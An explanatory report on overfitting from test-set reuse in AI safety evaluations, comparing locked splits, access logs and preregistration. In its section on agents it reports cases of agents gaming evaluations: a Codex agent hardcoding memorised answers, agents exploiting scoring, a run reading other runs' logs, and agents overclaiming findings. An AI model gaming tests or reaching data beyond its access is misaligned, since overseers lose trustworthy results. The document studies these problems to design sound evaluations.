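Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% in the four largest accuracy competitions. Public and private scores still matched closely in two of them. In the other two, the scores differed by about 1 point, but only one of those differences was in the direction that overfitting would produce.

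A statistical test gave a less clear result. Large gaps between public and private scores were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. They were least common among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but the test assumed that submissions were independent, which they weren't. Also, with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

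The researchers concluded that their findings "call into question" whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable. They suspect that differences between test data and real data are a bigger problem. If that holds for safety tests too, a team might gain more from collecting realistic requests than from guarding them.

However, Kaggle kept the private scores locked and used them to decide who won, so contestants who overfitted to the public scores risked losing. Kaggle also limited how often teams could submit. A company that reuses a test and publishes the score faces neither restraint.

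### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that different models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. Shared errors shrink the selection effect, as in the earlier example of safeguards tested on the same requests.

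Test size probably matters more. Mania and colleagues worked with 50,000 images and models that were 75.6% accurate. An exact calculation showed that researchers could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account raised that number about fourfold. It rose to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent.

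The way developers use scores may also limit overfitting to the test. Blum and Hardt note that developers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Mania and colleagues mention other work suggesting that developers make little use of old results, and that overfitting is harder when a test has many possible answers. They expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects.

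### Do these reasons hold for small safety tests?

A small safety test can't be reused as many times as a large one. With 200 requests and a true failure rate of 10%, the same kind of exact calculation covers only three versions fixed in advance, and only to within 5 points. Many safety tests are about the size of those in two of the Kaggle study's outliers, one with 400 public and 100 private test items and the other with 209 of each. The researchers named small test sets as a possible cause of the overfitting.

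Similarity between versions probably helps, because most versions of a safeguard are edits of an earlier one. A safeguard test usually has only two outcomes, harmful or harmless, so the benefit of having many possible answers doesn't apply.

Safety teams are also more likely than Kaggle contestants to look beyond the score and read the harmful answers to find out what went wrong, which reveals much more about the split than the score does. A count from 0 to 200 contains at most about 8 bits of information, while a list showing which 20 of 200 requests failed contains about 90. A team that writes a fix for each of those 20 requests can overfit to the split after using it once.

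The ImageNet and Kaggle studies date from 2019, before today's language models. Repeating them with language models is harder because old test items may have entered the training data. A gap between old and new items could then come from contamination, even if no developer had used the old scores.

In some of the 2026 work described earlier, small searches with language models had mixed results. A prompt for checking clinical notes and one redesigned navigation system lost their lead on new data, but the top-ranked training methods that AI agents found for ten failures still beat the untrained model. The searches differed in size and method, so they don't establish how common overfitting is, but they do show that developers of AI systems can't rely on Kaggle's reassuring record.

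### Setting a budget and correcting for uses

Before a team opens a small locked split for the first time, it should decide how many times it may use the split and what it will learn each time. Both decisions affect how strict the win rule has to be.

Suppose the team allows five uses. The custodian replies only "pass" or "fail" and retires the split after the first pass. The team can redesign its safeguard between tests, but it reaches the fifth test only if the first four failed. It could therefore have planned all five versions by deciding in advance what to try after each failure. This makes the correction for five fixed candidates valid, and each version must pass at the 1% level.

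If testing continues after a pass, the second version can depend on whether the first passed, the third on the results of the first two, and so on. Over five tests, that gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible versions. If the custodian returns the exact number of harmful answers, there are 201 possible replies to each test and about 1.6 billion possible versions.

The next table shows the effect on a test of 200 requests, again treating the old safeguard's failure rate as exactly 10%. The last column gives the chance that a version with a true failure rate of 6% would pass a single test.

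| Use of the split | Versions to correct for | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use | 1 | 12 | 58% |
| Five uses, pass or fail, stop at first pass | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| Five uses, pass or fail, continue after a pass | 31 | 8 | 15% |
| Five uses, exact count returned | 1.6 billion | Even 0 is too many | 0% |

The last row is a worst case. A real team would exploit the scores far less efficiently, but nobody can say exactly how much less, so the team can't safely replace 1.6 billion with a smaller number. Withholding the counts until the split is retired is much easier.

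If the team can use the split up to five times and stops at the first pass, it would need about 60% more requests to make up for the lower chance of passing. If it doesn't know how many tests it will want, it can divide its 5% error allowance among them, using a level of 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and half the previous level for each later test. The total never exceeds 5%, but passing gets harder with each version.

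Using a new split for each test doesn't remove the need to correct for multiple tests. If a team tests five versions with no real improvement on five new splits at the 5% level, it still has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. New splits do let the team examine its failures after each test without compromising the next one.

The correction should use the number of openings in the access log, including abandoned runs and unreported tests. Suppose a paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for its only final test, but the access log lists seven. Multiplying the p-value by seven gives 0.07, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the developers saw exact scores from the earlier tests, even that correction may be too small.

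A budget also needs a penalty for exceeding it. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues note that organisers of machine learning competitions disqualify contestants who access the test data too often and can bar their organisations from later contests. In one case, a lead scientist lost his job.

### Replacing items and reporting fresh results separately

A team that follows the FDA's advice to limit how often each case is used will eventually need new requests, and it has to be careful about which old ones it removes. Replacing the requests that the safeguard failed makes the test much too easy, although it would remove the ones that developers have probably studied most closely.

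Suppose a safeguard fails on 20 of 200 requests and the custodian replaces only those 20. If the safeguard always gives the same answer to the same request, it will pass the 180 old requests again. It will fail on about two of the 20 new ones, so its measured failure rate will fall from 10% to about 1% even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The custodian should instead replace a random selection of requests, or the whole batch.

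If a test mixes old and new requests, the team should report the two results separately, as the FDA recommends, and base its main claim on the new ones. The team needs about 430 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% failure rate on old requests and a 10% rate on new ones.

The team should also decide before the test whether to combine the two results. If it waits until it has seen both, it could choose to combine them only when the old requests improve the score.

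## What changes when AI agents search for the improvement?

AI agents can now do the whole search that the chatbot team did by hand. They write a new version, score it, read the failures and try again. An agent can try hundreds of versions overnight, so its best score is likely to be more inflated. It can also read any file it has access to, including files that nobody thought of as test data. But an agent can leave a complete trace of what it did, which makes an access log much easier to keep.

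### Hundreds of attempts

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 104 hours to train a small language model. The agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations, which covered 174 versions of the model.

At that pace, the chatbot team's agents could soon test 1,000 versions of a safeguard. If every version had a true failure rate of 10%, the best would let through about 8 harmful answers out of 200, compared with about 12 for the best of 20 versions. Fifty times as many attempts would therefore increase the bias by only about half. Adaptive reuse is the greater danger, because agents build each attempt on the results of earlier ones.

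The Athanor agents noticed the selection effect in their own results. From the second day, they re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The first scores were 0.4 points too high on average, and 1.1 points at most. These repeats only reveal luck in how a model happened to answer, because the questions stayed the same. A model that did well because the questions happened to suit it would do well in every repeat.

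It is less clear how much agents gain from feedback. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent built to write programs that find short patterns in DNA. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write the code, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. Smith compared ten variants of this loop with a simpler method, drawing independent programs from the same model and keeping the best. Seven of the ten variants did no better than the simpler method. The full version did worse, although it used seven to eight times as much text. The best results came from a loop that gave the agent only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt.

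Smith concludes from one task and one language model that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". The conclusion is broad for that much evidence, but where it holds, the winner's curse formula describes an agent's search well.

In a counterexample from Athanor's record, one agent read the answers that had reached the length limit, found that many were stuck in repetition, and changed the training method to prevent this. That change and a new set of training problems raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3. The agent could diagnose the repetition only because it saw every scored answer and not just the totals.

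Results from a long search can still hold up on fresh data. In an earlier search, Smith's agent received feedback on 15 of 132 DNA datasets. On the other 117, the resulting program beat a standard tool by 0.040 AUC, close to its 0.039 lead on all 132.

### An agent that memorised the answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) ran the same loop with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The task was to write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. After each experiment, the agent scored its program on the same 258 recordings and kept the change if it lowered the error score, which is 2 for an empty program.

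Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007 (lower is better), an apparent tenfold advantage for Codex. However, each Codex program had between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse identifiers, largely as memorised answers to particular recordings, while Claude's programs had none. The instructions didn't forbid memorising, and the failure reports included the correct answers. After 13 experiments, by which time all the Claude runs had stopped, Codex had only a modest lead.

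For a second study, the researchers divided the recordings into 151 for development and 107 for a final test, and told both agents about the division. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. The Codex programs now contained no memorised answers.

The paper's conclusion attributes this to "one paragraph of disclosure". But the paper acknowledges earlier that the researchers changed four things at once (they added the test set, announced it, hid the answers and isolated the runs), so the study can't show which of them mattered. Hiding the answers alone would have left Codex with much less to memorise.

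The changes didn't stop Codex from tuning its programs too closely to the development recordings. In two of its three runs, the error was about 0.008 on those recordings and about 0.08 on the test recordings, so the development score was still a very poor estimate of performance, even without memorised answers.

The test results also show how much a few items can affect a score. Codex's average error was 0.251 and Claude's was 0.121. Only two of the 107 test recordings contained no recitation, and one Codex program wrongly found verses in one of them, which added 0.5 to that program's error. On the rest of the score, Codex had the lower error, 0.085 against Claude's 0.121.

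The same two recordings affect the paper's claim that the best agent-written program beat the existing product tenfold (an error of 0.079 against 0.760). About two-thirds of the product's error came from one of these recordings, and without that part of the error the ratio is about three. The researchers also disclose that they chose the winning program partly by its test score.

### When the agent also judges the result

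An agent that runs a search often writes the conclusion as well. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how often such conclusions are wrong. Liu gave four agents simulated datasets, each with 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked them to find a forecast that would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, no predictor worked. The agents still claimed success in 16% to 44% of those, while a conventional test with a correction for multiple comparisons gave a false positive in 8%.

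Liu then added a sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. In a separate analysis, Liu ignored the agents' conclusions and applied a fixed statistical test to their forecasts for 360 later months, which the agents had never seen.

The table gives the results for the commercial agents. A weak effect here is a predictor that explains 1% of the variation in returns.

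| How the conclusion was reached | False claims of success | Weak real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own judgment | 16–44% | 57–84% |
| Agent told to use the 5% level | 0–3% | 6–45% |
| Fixed test on 360 unseen months | At most 5% | 25–28% |

The held-out test kept false claims low but missed about three-quarters of the real effects, partly because it had too little data. Even a forecast that used the right predictor with exactly the right weight would pass such a test only about 60% of the time with 360 months of data, and would need about 610 months to pass 80% of the time. The test presumably missed the other effects because the forecasts used the wrong predictor or estimated its effect badly.

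The added sentence worked better than the held-out test for one agent. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 detected 45% of the weak effects and made false claims in 3% of the datasets with no effect. But GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 6% of the weak effects with the same sentence. A team using a new agent on real data wouldn't know which result to expect, whereas the held-out test gave similar results for all three agents.

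The agents' own conclusions also depended on how Liu described earlier research. In another set of simulations, Sol claimed success in 19% of datasets when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 59% of the same datasets when told that earlier research had found a real signal.

Liu's held-out comparison was exploratory, and its error rates may not apply to safeguards, but the trade-off still does because a small locked split also misses modest improvements. A new safeguard that fails the test may therefore still be an improvement.

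### Keeping held-out scores from the agents

In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the training data, rewards or training schedule for small language models. The agents saw scores on a development benchmark, and the system chose the winner using those scores alone. The researchers then tested the winner on held-out benchmarks and stored the questions, answers and scores in a separate record that the agents didn't receive. Once a held-out result guides a revision, it counts as development feedback, and the revision must be tested on fresh held-out data.

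In one task, the agents chose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to train a model in mathematics. Late in the search, the average development score over three runs rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, while the held-out score fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. Each score is the share of 30 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries, so the held-out score fell by fewer than two problems per run. Ding and colleagues call the fall consistent with overfitting, but it could also be due to chance.

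Selection effects can return when researchers write up their results. The abstract reports a gain of up to 13.3 points over a simple baseline, the largest of 64 held-out comparisons in the paper's main results. Averaged over each task's four held-out benchmarks, gains on the same kind of measure ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 points.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues went further and didn't tell their agents that a held-out suite existed. Each of the six development tasks had a hidden counterpart. For mathematics, the agents worked with contest problems from early 2025, and the hidden suite used problems from November 2025 onwards. Scoring ran outside the agents' sandboxes, and only the system's operator could use the hidden suite.

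The agents could bring in public training data, which might contain test questions. Athanor therefore compares each row of new data with the items in both suites. It lists every sequence of 13 consecutive words in a test item and removes the row if at least half of those sequences appear in it. The agents learn only how many rows the check removed. The check catches copied text but will miss most paraphrases and translations, and it can't match items shorter than 13 words.

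The agents' final model scored 66.1 on the development suite, up from 16.1 before training, and 46.7 on the hidden suite, up from 8.7. A version trained by the model's developer scored 66.4 and 48.0. The agents' model was 1.3 points behind on the hidden suite, with a 95% interval from 4.0 points behind to 1.3 ahead.

After the campaign, the researchers added a second measurement that allowed longer answers, and on it the agents' model scored slightly higher than the other model on both suites. The abstract gives only these later figures. Neither measurement shows a clear difference between the two models, but a reader of the abstract might think the agents had narrowly won under rules fixed in advance.

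Hidden scores are no longer a test once they guide the search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. The agent being rewritten never saw its hidden scores, but the rewriting agent did, and the system kept a rewrite only if it raised the average hidden score. In eight days, the rewriting agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system kept seven, and the average rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

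The seven accepted rewrites prove little by themselves. If no rewrite made any difference and each got an independent, noisy score, a rule that accepts every new record would still accept about four out of 99 on average. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the scores used for selection can't show whether the gains carry over to other tasks, so they tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks that played no part in the search. These tests provide much better evidence of improvement. The final agent beat the original on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

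### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

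Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

The researchers kept the test labels out of the agents' sandboxes but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The paper calls the test set "held-out", but it was a development split, and the 0.97 result was the best of many attempts. Some agents also exploited the scoring, and a submission limit prevented this only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

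The study's better evidence comes from mathematics and coding datasets that played no part in this search. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to these datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The idea behind the best result worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much weaker there. If the researchers chose the settings by looking at the same test scores, these results may also be slightly inflated.

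The researchers also tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's judgments well enough, so the trial doesn't rule out the idea at that scale. But nobody could have predicted from the score of 0.97 which ideas would transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's held-out benchmarks partly addressed this problem.

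### What the agents' record adds

People rarely write down every idea they try and abandon, but software can log every attempt an agent makes. Athanor adds a line to its journal before it starts any request, so the journal includes failed and interrupted runs. It also saves the agents' transcripts and links each trained model to the code, data and earlier models used to make it.

A detailed record also helps people find out how an agent got its score. Askarbekuly and colleagues saved one version of the program per experiment and used a short script to count the verse identifiers in each final version. They also published the logs of runs they discarded.

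The record of what agents did may not show what people learned. Zhou, Wang and colleagues read the agents' transcripts after each campaign and improve the tools for the next one. If a team let held-out results guide such improvements, it would need a new held-out suite for the next campaign, even if the new agents had never seen the old suite.

An access log contains locked results and can leak them, so the team has to store it where agents can't read it. In an early attempt at Askarbekuly and colleagues' second study, a Codex run used the project's shared version history to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished program.

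### Is it enough to tell the agents about the split?

Telling agents that a held-out split exists takes almost no effort. An agent that expects its program to run on new recordings has a reason to write general code, and Codex stopped memorising answers after the researchers told it about the test set. One could conclude that a well-informed agent doesn't need a barrier.

But the researchers also changed three other things, so the evidence for disclosure alone is weak. They say the most valuable next step is an experiment that varies only disclosure. Their agents also used information that nobody had meant to provide. Besides the Codex run that read other runs' files, two Claude runs saved notes for future runs. Those notes had no effect only because the researchers never reused folder names.

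None of this broke an explicit rule. The researchers responded by giving each run a fresh copy of the project without history, logs or test data. They advise isolating runs "by construction, not instruction".

On tasks outside the selection benchmark, Srikanth and colleagues found that the rate at which agents exploited the scoring fell from 55% to 32% over the search, although nobody had selected for this. Better agents may therefore need less oversight, but 32% is still far too high for a safety claim to depend on agents behaving well.

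Disclosure may change how an agent uses the development data, for example by discouraging it from memorising answers, while technical exclusion prevents it from using the locked data at all. An outsider can check exclusion by inspecting file permissions and network access, but has no comparable way to check that an agent followed an instruction.

Hiding the test files from agents is not enough, because agents can get information about the hidden data in other ways. Wen and colleagues hid the labels but gave agents unlimited scores. In some of Liu's simulations, the same sequences of returns occurred in both the visible and the hidden months, so agents could exploit a pattern in the hidden data without seeing that data.

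Keeping agents out of a locked split also prevents them from finding labelling errors in it. In the Quran study, both agents independently pointed out the same probable labelling error in the development data, and a human reviewer confirmed it. This is one more reason to have a locked split's labels checked independently before the test.

For a safety claim, technical exclusion should be the requirement and disclosure a cheap addition.

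## How does a locked split compare with preregistration?

A locked test split controls what people or agents can find out by denying them access to the test data. Preregistration commits researchers to a plan without restricting their access to the data. The two guard against different mistakes, so a safety claim that others will rely on usually needs both.

### Preregistration and registered reports

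Researchers preregister a study by posting their plan on a registry, which records the date, before they see the results. US law requires registration for clinical trials. Social scientists adopted the practice later, mostly through general registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF).

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) base their case for preregistration on the difference between prediction and "postdiction". Researchers predict when they test an idea on new observations, and postdict when they explain observations they have already seen. Science needs both, but people easily mistake postdiction for prediction, because once they know an outcome they tend to believe they would have expected it. If a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, and one of five health measures improves, she may sincerely conclude that she had that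 measure in mind.

That mistake also makes p-values impossible to interpret, because nobody can count the tests the researchers would have run if the data had looked different. If they fix the analysis in advance, there are no such tests to count.

Nosek and colleagues call the theoretical argument for preregistration strong but say there isn't yet enough experimental evidence that it makes results more reproducible. They cite a sharp drop in positive results in a sample of clinical trials after researchers had to register their main outcomes. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites later work in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selection would produce both patterns, but so would a tendency for more careful researchers to preregister.

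In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and method before the results exist. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish. After the study, the reviewers check how well the researchers carried it out and whether they followed the plan, without judging how important the results seem. This also addresses the file-drawer effect, since the journal can't reject a study for finding nothing. However, somebody has to find qualified reviewers before the work can start, whereas anyone can post a dated plan in an afternoon.

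### Restricting choices or restricting information

Preregistration restricts researchers' choices but, unlike a locked split, doesn't restrict what they can learn from the test data beforehand. Suppose the chatbot team registers a plan to compare version 14 with the old safeguard, using one named judge model and counting every harmful answer. If the team later switches judges, anyone who reads the plan can tell. But the plan doesn't show whether the team had already tried version 14 on the same requests.

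While the split is locked, the team can pick any version, judge and threshold, but it can't pick the ones that happen to suit the locked requests because it has no scores on those requests. This protection ends when the team opens the split. If the result is disappointing, the team can still look for a more lenient judge or a weaker baseline.

A careful team freezes its analysis plan before it opens the split, which removes the temptation to choose an analysis that suits the results. But readers can't check this if the plan stays on the team's own computers. Preregistering the plan lets outsiders compare it with the paper.

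### What each remedy costs

In their working draft, Powell, Hosseini and colleagues compare the lock box with preregistration and two other remedies. The main advantage of preregistration is that researchers can use all their data in the final estimate, and the main disadvantage is that they can't tune the analysis, which may then perform poorly. A lock box allows unlimited tuning but leaves less data for each stage, because the team can't develop the analysis on the locked part or count the rest in the final result.

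Suppose the chatbot team has 600 harmful requests. If it preregisters one version and tests it on all 600, it can measure a 10% failure rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. If it locks half and develops on the other half, the margin is about 3.4 points.

Locking half the requests also makes it harder to detect a difference between two safeguards. If the safeguards disagree on 6% of requests, as in the third row of the earlier table on paired tests, a team testing on all 600 requests has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.8 points. With 300 requests, the improvement has to be 3.9 points for the team to have the same chance. Locking half the requests is therefore worthwhile if tuning on the other half makes the improvement at least 40% larger, which could easily happen with an untried safeguard. If the safeguard is finished and the team only wants to measure it, there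 is nothing to tune, so setting aside half the data for tuning would waste that half.

The third remedy, nested cross-validation, works like a series of lock boxes. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts. They set one part aside, tune on the other four, and then test on the one they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the five results. All the data contribute to the final estimate, but each round may end with different settings, so the average doesn't describe any single system. The method also requires automatic tuning, because a developer who has read the harmful answers in one round can't forget them in the next. A team could in principle start each round with a fresh AI agent that has no record of the other rounds.

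The fourth remedy is blind analysis, which physicists use. They hide or scramble the result of interest while they settle the rest of the analysis, then reveal it at the end. The chatbot team could mix the answers from both safeguards, remove the labels showing which safeguard produced each one, and then decide how to handle garbled answers or fix the judge's prompt. This also uses all the data. It doesn't help the team build a better safeguard, because developers need to know which version failed.

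Powell, Hosseini and colleagues recommend preregistration when researchers already have an analysis plan, and a lock box, preferably a large one, when people do some of the tuning by hand. Most work on safeguards involves such tuning. They also warn that a team that wants to try again after a disappointing locked result needs new data, not a reshuffle of the old data into new development and locked halves.

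### A two-part form for machine learning

Researchers can use a locked split and preregistration together. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a two-part registration form for studies that already have a test split. Before training anything, researchers fill in part A with the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. After tuning and before testing, they fill in part B with the final method and its settings, any planned extra analyses, any changes to part A, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

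The form lets researchers tune their models freely but fixes the question beforehand. Hofman and colleagues show why this matters, using an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could have published the first result as a success and never mentioned the second, even with a perfectly locked test split.

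Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions. Each used survey data on teenagers' habits to predict depression, with 12 possible outcome questions to choose from. Before the session, they received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each question but not what predicted it.

Several students found it hard to commit to a specific plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others named a general approach to handling missing values or selecting inputs but gave no details. One student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean and kept to it, despite later deciding that the most common value would be better.

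The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's size or settings and testing again. Two students also thought that people should be able to keep updating a registration. All six had just filled in a form meant to prevent reuse of the test data, so researchers probably need training as well as a form. A locked test split that the students could use only once would have protected the result whether or not they understood the reason for it.

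The study was small and had no comparison group, and the students described what they would do in an imagined situation. It shows how people misunderstand the form, but it doesn't measure how much the form improves published results.

Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to get, because a company that tests its model on fresh data every day will discover overfitting anyway. They don't expect it to fix a metric that measures real success poorly, test data that don't resemble real use, or the tendency to publish only positive results.

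### Trials in machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 tried the stricter format of a registered report, reviewing and accepting papers before the experiments were run. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues still don't require preregistration.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Gringras preregistered a study of six leading models, with 60,112 scored evaluations, that tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that organises the model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts for several copies of the model. One of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. The other two had average effects within 2 points of zero, a margin Gringras had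 preregistered as too small to matter.

The study had no new method to tune, so it suited preregistration. Gringras lists 29 choices open to the researcher, which gives some idea of how much freedom an unregistered evaluation would have. When Gringras rescored the answers with a simple keyword rule instead of a judge model, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed.

The original plan had a serious mistake. Its items for testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out to test factual recall. Gringras added a sycophancy test in an addendum to the registration and kept the old items as a comparison task with no safety content. Following the original plan exactly would have produced a worse study. Because the change is on record, readers can judge whether it was justified.

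Some AI studies have no test set to lock because the experiment itself is the evaluation. Vaccaro considers experiments of this kind that treat language models like human participants, for instance to see whether a number mentioned in passing biases the models' estimates. In a simulation with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the measured bias ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

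Under Vaccaro's proposed form, researchers report exact model versions, full prompts, rules for excluding answers and the history of pilot tests. A researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one has to report all 15. The chatbot team would also have to disclose its 20 versions, although readers would have to trust its count.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register a plan now and run the confirmatory test on a language model that doesn't exist yet, so they can't tune their prompts to it beforehand. A prompt that produces the desired result on one model often fails on another, so a result obtained by trying many prompts is likely to disappear on the new model. The plan has to define which future models qualify, precisely enough that an outsider could apply the rule. This method suits claims about language models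 in general, but not claims about a safeguard built for one particular chatbot.

Recent proposals for safety testing include both kinds of protection. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register harm categories and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment, and that independent bodies hold test data under controlled access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, calls for evaluators to register a protocol publicly after building a test and before running it, and to state which deviations they allow.

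### Six faults under four regimes

The table compares four ways of working. "Lock only" means nobody sees the locked data until the team has chosen its candidate, but the team publishes no plan or log.

| Fault | Neither | Lock only | Preregistration only | Both, with an access log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on test data | Possible | Prevented until the split is opened | Possible before the plan is filed | Prevented; early openings are in the log |
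| Switching the metric | Possible | Possible after opening | Visible to anyone who reads the plan | Visible to anyone who reads the plan |
| Changing the baseline | Possible | Possible after opening | Visible to anyone who reads the plan | Visible to anyone who reads the plan |
| Dropping failed runs | Possible | Possible | Visible only if fewer runs are reported than planned | Visible in the log |
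| Unreported studies | Possible | Possible | Visible if the registry is public | Visible in the registry and the log |
| Prior sight of the data | Possible | Prevented, but readers can't check | Possible and hidden | Visible in the log |

Suppose again that none of the team's 20 safeguards is better than the old one. Without a locked split or preregistration, the team reports that version 14 gave 12 harmful answers out of 200. If no version had scored that well, the team could have tried another judge.

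Suppose the team locks the split but doesn't preregister its analysis. Version 14 gets one run on 200 new requests and gives 19 harmful answers, while the old safeguard gives 20. The team could then compare version 14 with last year's safeguard, which gives 26, and announce a 27% cut. It could also try other metrics. With three metrics whose errors are independent, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false win is 14%.

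With only preregistration, the outcome depends on when the team registers its plan. The team could register all 20 versions before testing any and use the corrected limit of 8 harmful answers. That test would be valid, and version 14 would fail it. But the team could also register version 14 after seeing its 12 harmful answers, then test it again on the same 200 requests. The count would be about 12 again, and the team could truthfully report that it had preregistered the test.

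A third possibility is to register each version separately. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who preregisters every study and gets a positive result about once in 20 tries, as chance alone would produce. Readers can recognise this pattern only if they know about the other 19 studies. Some services make that difficult, such as AsPredicted, a popular site for short plans, where researchers can keep a completed form private forever.

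A team that uses a locked split, preregistration and an access log can tune on its development requests for as long as it likes. It then registers its win rule and the hash of version 14, and opens the locked split once. The 19 harmful answers don't meet the rule, so the team reports that version 14 failed. A reader can check that the plan was registered before the first opening in the log, count the openings, and confirm that the paper uses the registered metric and baseline. To cheat, the team would have to use copies of the data that the log doesn't cover.

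### A study with a registered rule and a single final test

Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, combined a locked split with preregistration in a study of AI models for biology. The models learn from gene activity in millions of cells and represent each new cell as a list of numbers. The researchers tested whether these lists are more useful than ordinary gene-activity measurements for predicting how strongly suppressing a gene changes a cell. They evaluated Geneformer, and later scGPT and UCE, on public data from experiments that suppress individual genes. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

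Before the final test, they fixed five training runs, all the settings and a rule for naming the outcome:

- The result is "strong" if the model beats the ordinary measurements by at least 0.02 on average and in at least four of the five runs, and beats lists of random numbers by at least 0.05 on average and in at least four runs.
- It is "invalid" if shuffling the model's lists among the data rows changes the average score by less than 0.02.
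- It is "capacity only or ambiguous" if the random numbers beat the ordinary measurements by at least 0.01.
- It is "partial" if none of these applies and the model beats either the ordinary measurements or the random numbers on average.
- Otherwise there is no replication.

The study had two phases, each using a different type of human cell. The test data had 345 rows in the first phase and 1,565 in the second. The researchers kept all rows about the same gene in the same split. In each phase, they locked the design, rehearsed on training and validation data, and then ran the final test. They also confirmed that the final program reproduced the validation scores from the rehearsal.

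| Model | Phase | Average lead over ordinary measurements | Runs with a lead of at least 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 1 | +0.005 | 1 of 5 |
| Geneformer | 2 | +0.029 | 3 of 5 |
| scGPT | 1 | −0.019 | 1 of 5 |
| scGPT | 2 | −0.022 | 0 of 5 |
| UCE | 1 | −0.005 | 1 of 5 |
| UCE | 2 | −0.079 | 0 of 5 |

Every model easily beat the random numbers, so all six results counted as partial replications.

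Geneformer's second phase failed the registered rule with a result that many papers would have reported as a success. Its average lead was above 0.02, and the 95% interval, from 0.017 to 0.044, excluded zero. But the rule required four of the five runs to qualify, and only three did. A fourth run, with a lead of 0.0175, missed by 0.0025. Without a rule fixed in advance, the researchers could easily have required only three runs or dropped the requirement altogether.

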